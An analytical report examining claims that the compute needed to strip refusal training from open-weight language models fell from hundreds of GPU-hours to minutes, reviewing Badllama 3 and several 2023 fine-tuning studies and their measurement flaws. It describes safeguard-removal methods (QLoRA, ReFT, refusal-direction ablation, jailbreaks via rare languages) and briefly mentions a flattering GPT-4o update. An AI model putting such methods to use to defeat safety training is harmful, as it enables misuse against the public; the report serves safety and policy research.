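# How the Compute Needed to Remove Safety Training from Language Models Fell, 2022 to 2024

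## What does it mean to remove safety training, and how is the cost counted?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Most developers of chat models also train them to refuse requests that could lead to harm, which is called safety training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models.

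Removing safety training means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests but keeps its general abilities. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a paper from Palisade Research, put the computing time this takes at hundreds of hours in 2022 and minutes in 2024. To interpret such figures, readers need to know which hours are counted and what qualifies as a successful removal.

### What the developer puts in

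Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is a useful example because the company published the model both with and without safety training and described the work in detail. The first stage was pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) slightly better (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, took 1,720,320 hours of processor time on NVIDIA A100s, a type of data-centre processor. The resulting model has wide knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or decline them.

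Meta took several more months to turn the base model, Llama 2, into the chat model, Llama 2-Chat. Annotators supplied 27,540 prompts with example answers, including some harmful requests paired with safe replies. They also compared more than a million pairs of the model's own replies, and Meta used their choices to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. It then trained the chat model to give replies that scored well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to make successive versions misbehave, and Meta used their findings in further training. For the 7-billion-weight version, the number of prompts that drew an unsafe reply fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour.

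The paper illustrates the effect with two replies to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model wrote a usable email about a robbed traveller, while the final version declined and explained that scams are unethical.

*Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, gives an outside estimate of about $8 million for the comparison data and $20–45 million for the whole project. Only part of that money went to safety. In one experiment Touvron and colleagues used roughly 0.9 million helpfulness samples and 0.1 million safety samples, so if every comparison cost the same, safety accounted for roughly a tenth of the $8 million. The team also stopped collecting written safety examples after a few thousand, because the model had already begun to generalise from them.

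### Why holding the weights is enough

Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Nothing in the weights prevents further fine-tuning, so anyone who has them can use the same kind of procedure to train the model to comply. There are two ways to do this.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. According to a figure Volkov cites, this takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory for a model with 65 billion weights, or about ten 80-gigabyte A100s.

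Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA, the most common form, trains 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which helps make it possible to fine-tune large models on a single processor.

Companies that keep their weights private have safeguards besides refusals. They filter what goes into the model and what comes out, watch accounts for misuse, and can withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why none of these safeguards carries over to open-weight models. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program, and a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. Nobody else sees that user's requests. The developer can't withdraw the model either.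 In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found it excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. Any protection an open-weight model has must therefore be in the weights themselves.

### GPU-hours, FLOP and dollars

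The compute needed to remove safety training is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) running for one hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of the kind used in training. The dollar cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the GPU's hourly rental price.

The speed of the chip links the first two units. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* lists a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so an A100-hour holds at most

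312 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Real training runs fall short of the peak because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per weight per token, which for the largest Llama 2 gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this by Meta's 1,720,320 A100-hours gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per A100-hour, or 43% of the peak.

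Newer chips do more computation per hour. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press article, reports a worked example from the European Commission in which 370,000 hours on H100s, the A100's successors, come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, about 3.6 times what Meta got from an A100. A laboratory that repeated an old A100 experiment on H100s could therefore report about 70% fewer GPU-hours without improving its method.

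A run that uses more GPU-hours can cost less money. Volkov removed the refusals of Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model with 8 billion weights, in 5 minutes on an A100 and in 30 minutes on a T4, a much slower chip. The T4 run used six times as many GPU-hours but was cheaper, because Google offers T4s for free through its Colab service, while the A100 run cost up to 50 cents at most cloud providers. FLOP are the better unit for judging whether methods have improved, since a run takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. Dollars are closer to what the person doing the run pays.

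Pretraining the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, a slightly smaller model of the previous generation, took 184,320 A100-hours, about two million times as long as five minutes.

Such figures usually cover only the run that worked, so five minutes is the time needed to repeat an attack that someone has already worked out. For *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight safeguards, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched through 40 trial configurations for each pairing of a model with an attack and reported the best. If the trials took equally long, the winning run used a fortieth of the computation. GPU-hours also leave out the time of the person who prepared the examples and checked the results.

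### What the success measures record

To find out whether a removal has worked, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and sort the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share with which, in the opinion of some judge, it complied:

attack success rate = (requests judged successful) / (requests tested).

If a judge can assign only those two outcomes, their rates add up to 100%. The judge may be a person, a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta had three people grade each reply to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. The majority decided, and the two lowest grades counted as violations.

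Both rates record whether the model tried to answer. Volkov points out that a model with a high attack success rate may be producing gibberish. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the rate of attempted answers can exceed the rate of answers that pass a check of their content. It tested eight jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that an unaltered model complies. One translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. With 50 requests to each of three models, a judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 replies (96.0%) as successes. A judge that rated the content of the replies passed 4 (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies merely translated the request back into English.

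The stricter judge followed the scoring scheme in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) devised it after finding that existing evaluations overstated success compared with human judgement. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply is marked from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, and its score is (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8, which runs from 0 to 1. The scheme marks down empty replies, but a detailed, confident and wrong answer can still earn full marks.

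Rates from different studies are hard to compare even when the judges are good. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring attack success in the literature, eight of which used custom test requests. The number of tries also matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison that gave one method a single try per request and its rival 392. A model that complies with a given request 1% of the time will comply at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The paper covers prompting, not altered weights, but the arithmetic holds for any model whose replies vary. Figures from different years for the compute needed to remove safety training are therefore comparable only if the removal achieved the same result.

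### Why general ability needs its own test

Training that suppresses refusals can also damage a model's other abilities. Hossain and colleagues ran one search to maximise only the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from China. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. The attack succeeded on the harmfulness score, but the resulting model would be of little use. They therefore count a removal as successful only if general ability largely survives, and in their main results they allow a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro.

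Volkov also tested general ability and reported minimal loss, which is consistent with most of the scores. After the standard PEFT treatment, Llama 3 8B fell from 58.0% to 57.5% on a broad knowledge test. On school mathematics, however, it fell from 76.0% to 67.6%. That is more than a minimal loss, but these were shortened versions of the tests, so a difference of that size may be partly noise.

Jailbreaks similarly reduce a model's performance. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then bypassed the refusals and found that accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss has shrunk as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

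### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to help with a harmful task because it refuses or because it never learned the subject. Removing safety training overcomes only the first obstacle. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, before they are trained to refuse. Fine-tuning away the refusals gives access to that knowledge and adds hardly any. Hossain and colleagues distinguish refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones, in which the developer tries to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, for instance by filtering the pretraining text. Defeating an ignorance-based safeguard is a different task that takes different resources, because someone has to find suitable material and teach the model the missing subject.

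Removing safety training does not enable a model to recite text it does not remember, as Volkov's results illustrate. The tests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In most of its categories any real attempt counts as a success, but in the copyright category the model must reproduce the protected text correctly. After the standard treatment, Llama 3 8B's success rates in the six other categories rose from between 0 and 23% to between 86 and 97%, while its copyright rate fell from 27% to 17%. The copyright rate for the 70-billion-weight version barely changed, from 33% to 32%.

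Many early open-weight models had no safety training to remove. Touvron and colleagues list BLOOM, the first LLaMA and Falcon as publicly released pretrained models without the heavy tuning given to commercial chat products. As late as 2024, Volkov wrote that most open-weight models had no safety fine-tuning, giving GPT-J, from 2021, as an example. In 2022, someone who wanted an unrestricted open-weight model could download one, but getting it to follow instructions took computing time.

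## Where does the claim of a fall from hundreds of hours to minutes come from?

Volkov's *Badllama 3* gives all three figures in one sentence of its introduction and explains them in a short appendix. The 2022 figure, hundreds of GPU-hours, is his estimate of the computing time needed to teach an untuned model to follow instructions. The 2023 figure, tens of hours, is based on a private communication about an earlier Palisade study. The 2024 figure, minutes, is the time he took to remove safety training from a model that had it.

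### What Volkov measured in 2024

The work began as a four-week project for an AI alignment course run by BlueDot, a training organisation. In the project summary, Volkov compared his result with only one earlier figure, the "tens of GPU-hours and $200" of the previous Palisade study, and reported removing the safety training in 30 minutes at no cost. The full paper followed on 1 July 2024, less than eleven weeks after Meta released Llama 3. Twenty days after that release, someone had posted a modified copy of the 70-billion-weight version (70B). People therefore already knew that the safety training could be removed, and the paper's main addition was a measurement of the time and money this took.

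Volkov tried three methods. The standard one was QLoRA, which combines LoRA with quantisation, storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. The second, ReFT, adjusts the model's intermediate results instead of its weights and trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The third, Ortho, involves no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal and cancels it.

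The 5-minute A100 run described earlier used QLoRA on the 8B model. The same method took 45 minutes on the 70B model and cost less than $2.50. For both models, the result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copies of Llama 3 without repeating the computation.

These two times are consistent with each other. The larger model has 8.75 times as many weights and its run took nine times as long, which is about what one would expect if the same examples passed through both. Five minutes is also a believable figure in itself. At the speed Meta reached in pretraining Llama 2, an A100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations in five minutes. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that is enough to train an 8B model on

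(4.1 × 10¹⁶) / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 850,000 tokens.

Volkov had two sets of question-and-answer pairs from Palisade's earlier studies, one of about 5,000 pairs and one of about 18,000. He does not state which set he used in the timed run, but the smaller one fits the token budget better. The budget allows 170 tokens per pair for the smaller set, or roughly a paragraph, and 47 for the larger.

The times for the newer methods are harder to interpret. Volkov gives 1 minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B in the abstract, and a further saving of three to five times from newer methods in the introduction. A drop from 5 minutes to 1 fits that range, but a drop from 45 to 30 is a saving of only 1.5 times. The 1-minute and 30-minute times are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the larger model took 30 times as long with less than nine times the weights. They may come from different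 methods, or the longer one may include other work, such as loading the model, but there is no way to tell because Volkov gives no breakdown by method.

For each of the three methods, the table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates on HarmBench requests across the six categories other than copyright, and the score on a shortened test of school mathematics.

| | 8B: attack success | 8B: maths | 70B: attack success | 70B: maths |
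|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0–23% | 76.0% | 6–40% | 91.6% |
| QLoRA | 86–97% | 67.6% | 91–100% | 87.0% |
| ReFT | 91–96% | 70.4% | 77–96% | 83.8% |
| Ortho | 86–98% | 71.4% | 80–100% | 92.5% |

Volkov writes in the abstract that attack performance stayed constant while the computation fell. This can be checked by adding up the category percentages, which all fit whole numbers of replies to 300 requests. The unaltered 8B model complied with 34 of the 300. After QLoRA, ReFT and Ortho it complied with 280, 281 and 282, so the claim holds for the small model. The 70B model went from 64 to 290 with QLoRA and 282 with Ortho, but only to 260 with ReFT, so one of the two newer methods was noticeably less effective on the larger model.

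The altered models seem to have lost some mathematical ability. Five of the six scored lower in maths than the originals, by between 4.5 and 8.3 points. This is weaker evidence than five separate results would be, because all the altered models of one size are compared with the same baseline score. Noise could also explain part of the drop, since QLoRA raised the 8B model's score on a commonsense test from 68.2% to 72.7%, which the training did not aim to do. On the other tests, most changes were within three points.

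The speed and success rate reported for Ortho come from different runs. Volkov took the benchmark scores from weights that another research team had sent him, and estimated the running time on his own data. The method also needs a search for good settings, which takes computation of its own.

Volkov wrote only that the harmful answers looked reasonably good to the naked eye. He promised a proper comparison in a second version of the paper, due on 12 August 2024. He also planned to publish evaluations that others could reproduce, test Ortho himself, repeat the ability tests for ReFT, which he called brittle, and chart the running time and FLOP of every method. In January 2026 the preprint record still listed only the version of 1 July 2024, and in February 2026 Palisade's page on Volkov's work linked to nothing newer. The planned material may have been published elsewhere, but without it,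 no FLOP figures support the abstract's statement that newer methods cut FLOP.

### The figure for 2022

Volkov derived the first point of the trend from Alpaca, a model built at Stanford University. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, took the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA and trained it on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers. The training took 3 hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours. Volkov then scaled this up to the largest LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights:

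24 × 65/7 ≈ 223 GPU-hours.

The scaling is reasonable because the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of weights. A model too large for one processor also adds delays, so Volkov treats the result as a lower bound and writes "more than 200". But the bound applies only to repeating that particular recipe. Taori and colleagues described the 3 hours as their initial run and noted that more efficient training could reduce the cost.

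The 2022 date is wrong because nobody could have run this training before 2023. Meta's paper on LLaMA appeared in February 2023, and Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March. The appendix's sources are also easy to misread because of a numbering slip. Volkov numbers the three dates from 1 to 3 and then adds three numbered notes, but the first note sets out which models he compares, so each source is numbered one too high. Alpaca therefore appears to be the source for 2023, but it must be the source for 2022 because it is the only one that yields hundreds of hours.

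Moving the first point to March 2023 makes the apparent fall steeper, shortening it to about 16 months from two years. The more serious problem is that the Stanford team built Alpaca by teaching a base model to follow instructions of every kind, from writing emails to answering questions, not by removing safety training. That task needs broad training data, and Alpaca's 52,000 examples are about three times the number in Volkov's larger set and ten times the number in his smaller one. The difference in computing time therefore partly reflects the difference in the task.

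One could still argue for including Alpaca, because few open-weight models had safety training at the time and instruction training was a practical way to get a capable and compliant model. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca. On that reading, the trend tracks the compute needed to obtain an unrestricted assistant. That is a legitimate thing to track, but it differs from the quantity Volkov names, the GPU-hours needed for "removing safety".

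The 24 GPU-hours do not include generating the examples, which the Stanford team did with a commercial OpenAI model. The team put the cost of the computation at under $100 and the cost of the examples at under $500.

### The figure for 2023

The second point does concern the removal of safety training. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, undid the refusals of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. They published no GPU-hours, but they did state the price they assumed, $1.50 per GPU-hour, which sets a ceiling:

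$200 / $1.50 ≈ 133 GPU-hours.

Volkov's "tens of hours" lies below that ceiling. He cites a private communication for the figure, so readers can't check whether the run took 20 hours or 90. But he was in a good position to know, since he and three of the four people who did the earlier work listed Palisade as their affiliation. The order of magnitude is probably right.

The two papers give different accounts of how the 2023 model was fine-tuned. Gade and colleagues wrote that the cost stayed under $200 "even without any Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning techniques". Volkov describes the same work as QLoRA with 8-bit weights, which is a parameter-efficient technique. If the 2023 run updated every weight, the switch to parameter-efficient fine-tuning could help explain why costs fell by 2024. If it already used QLoRA, the drop must have another cause.

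### Were the models equally able?

Volkov states in the appendix that he compares models with a score similar to Llama 3 8B's on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. Some such rule is sensible, because otherwise the compute needed to remove safety training would seem to fall whenever a researcher chose a smaller, weaker model.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scores 68.4%, according to Meta's model card. *LLaMA* (2023) reports 63.4% for the plain 65-billion-weight model and 68.9% after brief instruction training, so the first point of the trend meets the rule well enough. The second point does not, because every reported score for Llama 2 13B is at least 13 points below that of Llama 3 8B. The same model card lists Llama 2 13B at 53.8% before chat training and 47.8% after it, and Touvron and colleagues reported 54.8% for the version without chat training.

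| Volkov's date | GPU-hours | Model | MMLU | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hundreds | LLaMA 65B | 63.4%, or 68.9% with instruction training | Scaled up from Alpaca, March 2023 |
| 2023 | Tens | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 47.8% | Private communication |
| 2024 | Minutes | Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | Volkov's own run |

The Llama 2 model that comes closest to the rule is the one with 70 billion weights, which scored 69.7% before chat training. (Its chat version managed only 52.9% on Meta's figures, so among the safety-trained versions there is no good match.) Scaling the 2023 figure to that size, as Volkov scaled Alpaca, means multiplying by 70/13, or about 5.4. If the original run took 40 hours, the result is

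40 × 70/13 ≈ 215 GPU-hours,

which is almost exactly the estimate for 2022. Original runs of 20 and 90 hours would give about 108 and 485. Once both points obey the paper's own rule, there is no clear fall between them.

This calculation shows only that the step from hundreds to tens depends on comparing a 65-billion-weight model with one that is a fifth of its size and considerably less capable. It doesn't establish how much compute the job took in 2023. A measured figure for a model of the right size is better evidence than a scaled one, and Volkov also cites a Palisade study that used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B.

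### How much of the trend survives

The last point is sound as a measurement. Volkov ran a standard method on a named model and chip, and he reported both the attack success rates and the effect on the model's ability. The two QLoRA times are consistent with each other and with simple arithmetic. However, the result has not been replicated from published materials, because he kept the training data private and the paper did not include the reproducible evaluations.

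The size of the fall depends heavily on which 2024 run is compared with the 223 hours estimated from Alpaca. The 8B model took five minutes, about 2,700 times less, and this comparison follows the rule that the models should be equal in ability. Much of the difference arises because Llama 3 8B reaches the same MMLU score as LLaMA 65B with an eighth of the weights. The 70B model, which is close to LLaMA 65B in size, took 45 minutes, about 300 times less. Neither ratio measures how much the compute needed to remove safety training fell, because the 223 hours are extrapolated from a different task. The trend line is an estimate, and only its end point comes from an experiment in the paper.

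## What did other studies report?

For 2023, Volkov's trend relies on a single study, by Gade and colleagues. It was one of four papers that appeared in October 2023 and reported what it took to undo a chat model's refusals. The lowest GPU time published for any of their runs was at most one GPU-hour, while Volkov gives tens of hours for the year.

### Four papers from October 2023

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion weights. They updated every weight, using 100 question-and-answer pairs and at most one GPU-hour. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions from categories left out of the training data. The original models gave violating answers to 0–25.5% of the questions, and the fine-tuned models to 98–99.5%. Because some replies opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, the team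 checked by hand whatever a simple filter let through.

General ability barely changed. Llama 2-Chat 13B's average score on six tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1, and the 7B version's rose from 47.2 to 47.3. The 13B model's violation rate on the questions was 93.0% with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500 or 2,000.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on only 10 examples. One of the models was GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI keeps its weights private, so the researchers used the company's paid fine-tuning service, which keeps the resulting model on OpenAI's servers. The job cost less than $0.20. The researchers sent the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

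The same paper reports full fine-tuning of an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 7B. Ten examples raised its share of worst-grade replies from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 and 100 examples each raised it to about 80%. The ten-example run took only five updates to the weights, but the paper gives no GPU time for it. The 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a price OpenAI set, so it is a poor measure of the compute used. OpenAI can also block this kind of fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues told the company about their results before publishing them.

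Fine-tuning sometimes removes safety training by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, the same data behind Volkov's figure for 2022. The share of replies given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat 7B.

The largest model in the four papers was Llama 2-Chat 70B. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, altered it with quantised LoRA on a single GPU. They spent less than $200 on generating the training examples and renting the GPU. On their own test of 783 harmful requests, refusals fell from 744 to 5. They counted the altered model's refusals with a phrase filter and with a human reader, and reported the higher number. MMLU accuracy rose from 62% to 63%. The October 2023 version of the paper gives the $200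 as a budget "per model", but a May 2024 revision drops those words, so it is not quite clear how many models the money covered.

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak on the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models. Without it, the models refused nearly all the requests in AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. With it, they refused between 35% and 55%. Someone who needed only an occasional answer could therefore get one without altering the model.

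Gade and colleagues, who altered the 13B version for less than $200, used the same two tests. On AdvBench, refusals fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when the model had three tries at each request. Contractors judged replies to the 783 requests without knowing which model had written them. They found that the altered model complied about 99.5% of the time in most categories and 90% of the time for hate speech. A separate rater rated its answers between moderately and very helpful. Gade and colleagues also tested a modified version of Llama 2 13B that anyone could download for free, which refused 13.26% of the AdvBench requests.

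The two $200 figures are not independent. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish also wrote the 13B study, with a fourth author, and both papers acknowledge the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, for the use of its computing cluster.

### An hour or tens of hours for the same model

Yang and colleagues and Gade and colleagues both removed safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, and both reported doing so without parameter-efficient methods. Yang's team needed at most one GPU-hour, while Gade's team, according to Volkov, needed tens. If "tens" means at least 20, the compute used in these two papers from the same month differs by a factor of at least 20.

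The size of the fall from 2023 to 2024 depends on which 2023 figure is the starting point. Volkov needed five minutes for Llama 3 8B, which is a 240- to 1,080-fold fall from 20–90 hours but a 12-fold fall from one hour. The 2023 figures therefore differ from each other by 20 to 90 times, more than the 12-fold fall from the lower figure to 2024.

Even the factor of 12 may be too high, since one hour is an upper limit. Yang and colleagues' examples averaged about 180 words, and the training went over them repeatedly. For the 7B models this comes to roughly 600,000 tokens, and by the rule of six operations per weight per token the run required

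6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁵) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

At the speed Meta reached in pretraining Llama 2, an A100 would do this in about three minutes. The same assumption gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for Volkov's five-minute run. A short job on several processors wastes a larger share of its time than a long pretraining run, so the real training probably took longer than three minutes. But by this estimate, removing a small model's refusals took no more arithmetic in October 2023 than in July 2024.

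The most likely reason for the gap within 2023 is the amount of training data. Volkov says Gade and colleagues trained on about 18,000 pairs, 180 times as many as Yang and colleagues. The difference in computation was probably smaller, because Yang and colleagues trained on their smaller set many times over. According to Yang and colleagues' results, most of the extra pairs were unnecessary.

Gade and colleagues wanted to show that $200 was enough, so they did not need to find the minimum. All the figures from 2023 are upper bounds: "less than $200", "within 1 GPU hour", "less than $0.20". Such bounds can fall because the task takes fewer resources than before or because somebody has tried harder to economise. Volkov set out to minimise the time, so both explanations may apply to his result.

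A real fall is more plausible for large models. Yang and colleagues did not attempt the largest Llama 2 because of hardware limits, so the only 2023 figure for a 70B model comes from Lermen and colleagues. Their $200 would also have bought at most 133 GPU-hours at the price that Gade and colleagues assumed. That is well below the 215 hours obtained earlier by scaling up a 40-hour run on the 13B model, and it is better evidence because it comes from an actual 70B run. Volkov's 45 minutes for Llama 3 70B is up to 180 times less, but the true ratio could be much smaller because the 133 hours are also an upper limit.

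Llama 2-Chat 70B is also closer in ability to Llama 3 8B than Meta's figures suggest, so the pair better fits Volkov's rule of comparing equally able models. Lermen and colleagues measured Llama 2-Chat 70B's MMLU score at 62%, nine points above the score on Meta's model card and six points below Llama 3 8B's.

### Costs reported since then

Lermen and colleagues added Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, in their May 2024 revision. Volkov reports that the training took tens of minutes. Mixtral scored 68.3% on MMLU before the training and 67.6% after, so it is almost exactly as capable as Llama 3 8B.

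Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activations. Ortho, the training-free edit that Volkov tried, is based on this finding. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of edit with fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The original models mostly complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

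The edit took less compute than fine-tuning and did less damage. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models' answers typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals', with smaller losses in larger models, while the edited models answered about as well as before. On a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, both methods caused hardly any loss. Lermen and colleagues reported that general ability had survived on the basis of two multiple-choice tests, which could have missed a decline in the quality of written answers.

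Dombrowski and colleagues call the computational effort "relatively minimal" and report using eight H100s, but give neither hours nor dollars. Even with that hardware, they had to store the 405B model's weights with fewer bits to fine-tune it, and they could not apply the edit to it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI used further reinforcement learning to bring the refusal rate of its own model, gpt-oss, close to 0%, while benchmark scores held up. The description of this step doesn't give its cost.

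The only dollar figure from 2026 is for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation that rated the model's dual-use capabilities as similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news summary, the evaluators cut refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work. Both accounts are second-hand, but they give the same cost. The $500 is more than any of the 2023 papers reported, but Kimi K2.5 is also far more capable than the models in those papers, so the figure doesn't show whether the cost for a given level of ability has continued to fall.

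*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy paper from October, still cites the old $200 figures for the 13B and 70B models. It also describes removal as far cheaper with public weights than through a company's fine-tuning service. The 2023 prices do not support this. Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents to use OpenAI's service, while a single GPU-hour cost $1.50 at Gade and colleagues' price.

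### The published costs in one table

Empty cells mean the source gives no figure. The time for Mixtral and the numbers of examples for the two $200 studies come from Volkov.

| Study and date | Model | Method | Examples | Cost | What the cost includes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Oct 2023 | Eight chat models, 7B and 13B | Full fine-tuning | 100 | At most 1 GPU-hour | Training | Violations on 200 questions: 0–25.5% before, 98–99.5% after |
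| Qi and colleagues, Oct 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | 10 | Under $0.20 | Service fee | Worst-grade replies to 330 requests: 1.8% before, 88.8% after |
| Qi and colleagues, Oct 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Full fine-tuning | 10 | | | Worst-grade replies to 330 requests: 0.3% before, 50.0% after |
| Lermen and colleagues, Oct 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | PEFT | About 5,000 | Under $200 | Generating data and renting a GPU | 70B refusals of 783 requests: 95% before, 0.6% after |
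| Gade and colleagues, Oct 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Full fine-tuning by their account, PEFT by Volkov's | About 18,000 | Under $200 | Training at $1.50 per GPU-hour | Refusals of 520 requests: 99.0% before, 2.1% after |
| Lermen and colleagues, May 2024 | Mixtral | PEFT | | Tens of minutes | Training | |
| Volkov, July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | PEFT | About 5,000 or 18,000 | 5 minutes on an A100, under $0.50 | Training | Compliance with 300 requests: 11% before, 93% after |
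| Volkov, July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | PEFT | About 5,000 or 18,000 | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Training | Compliance with 300 requests: 21% before, 97% after |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025 | Llama 3, 1B to 405B | Fine-tuning | 51 | | | Compliance: mostly under 5% before, up to 95% after |
| *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | Reinforcement learning | | | | Refusals near 0% after |
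| Nexairi Mentis, on an evaluation of April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Fine-tuning | | Under $500 | Computation; about ten hours of work come on top | Refusals: 100% before, 5% after |

### Why the costs are hard to compare

Only Lermen and colleagues clearly count the cost of producing the training examples. Leaving it out matters more as training gets cheaper. The Alpaca team's examples cost about one cent each. At that rate, Volkov's smaller dataset would cost up to $48, roughly a hundred times as much as his 50-cent training run, though he already had the data. Yang and colleagues trained on only 100 pairs, but they selected these from 23,384 that they had commercial models generate, which would cost more than $200 at the same rate. Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from an existing dataset.

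As usual, the 2023 costs leave out failed runs and the researchers' time. The ten hours for Kimi K2.5 is the only labour figure in the table. It may include some trial and error, but it's unclear from the summaries what the evaluator did in that time.

Dollar figures depend on the assumed rental price. Volkov put the cost of a 45-minute run at $2.50 at most, which implies a price of up to $3.33 per hour. At Gade and colleagues' price of $1.50 per hour, the same run would have cost $1.13. Measuring in GPU-hours avoids this problem, but the number of hours depends on the chip.

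The outcome measures differ even more. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both fully fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, but reported success rates of 98.5% and 80.0%, respectively. Their training data and settings differed, but the scoring could explain much of the gap. Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the worst of five grades, while Yang and colleagues counted every violation. Two people who graded the harmfulness of the replies in Yang and colleagues' study gave 76% of them the worst grade, which is close to Qi and colleagues' 80.0%.

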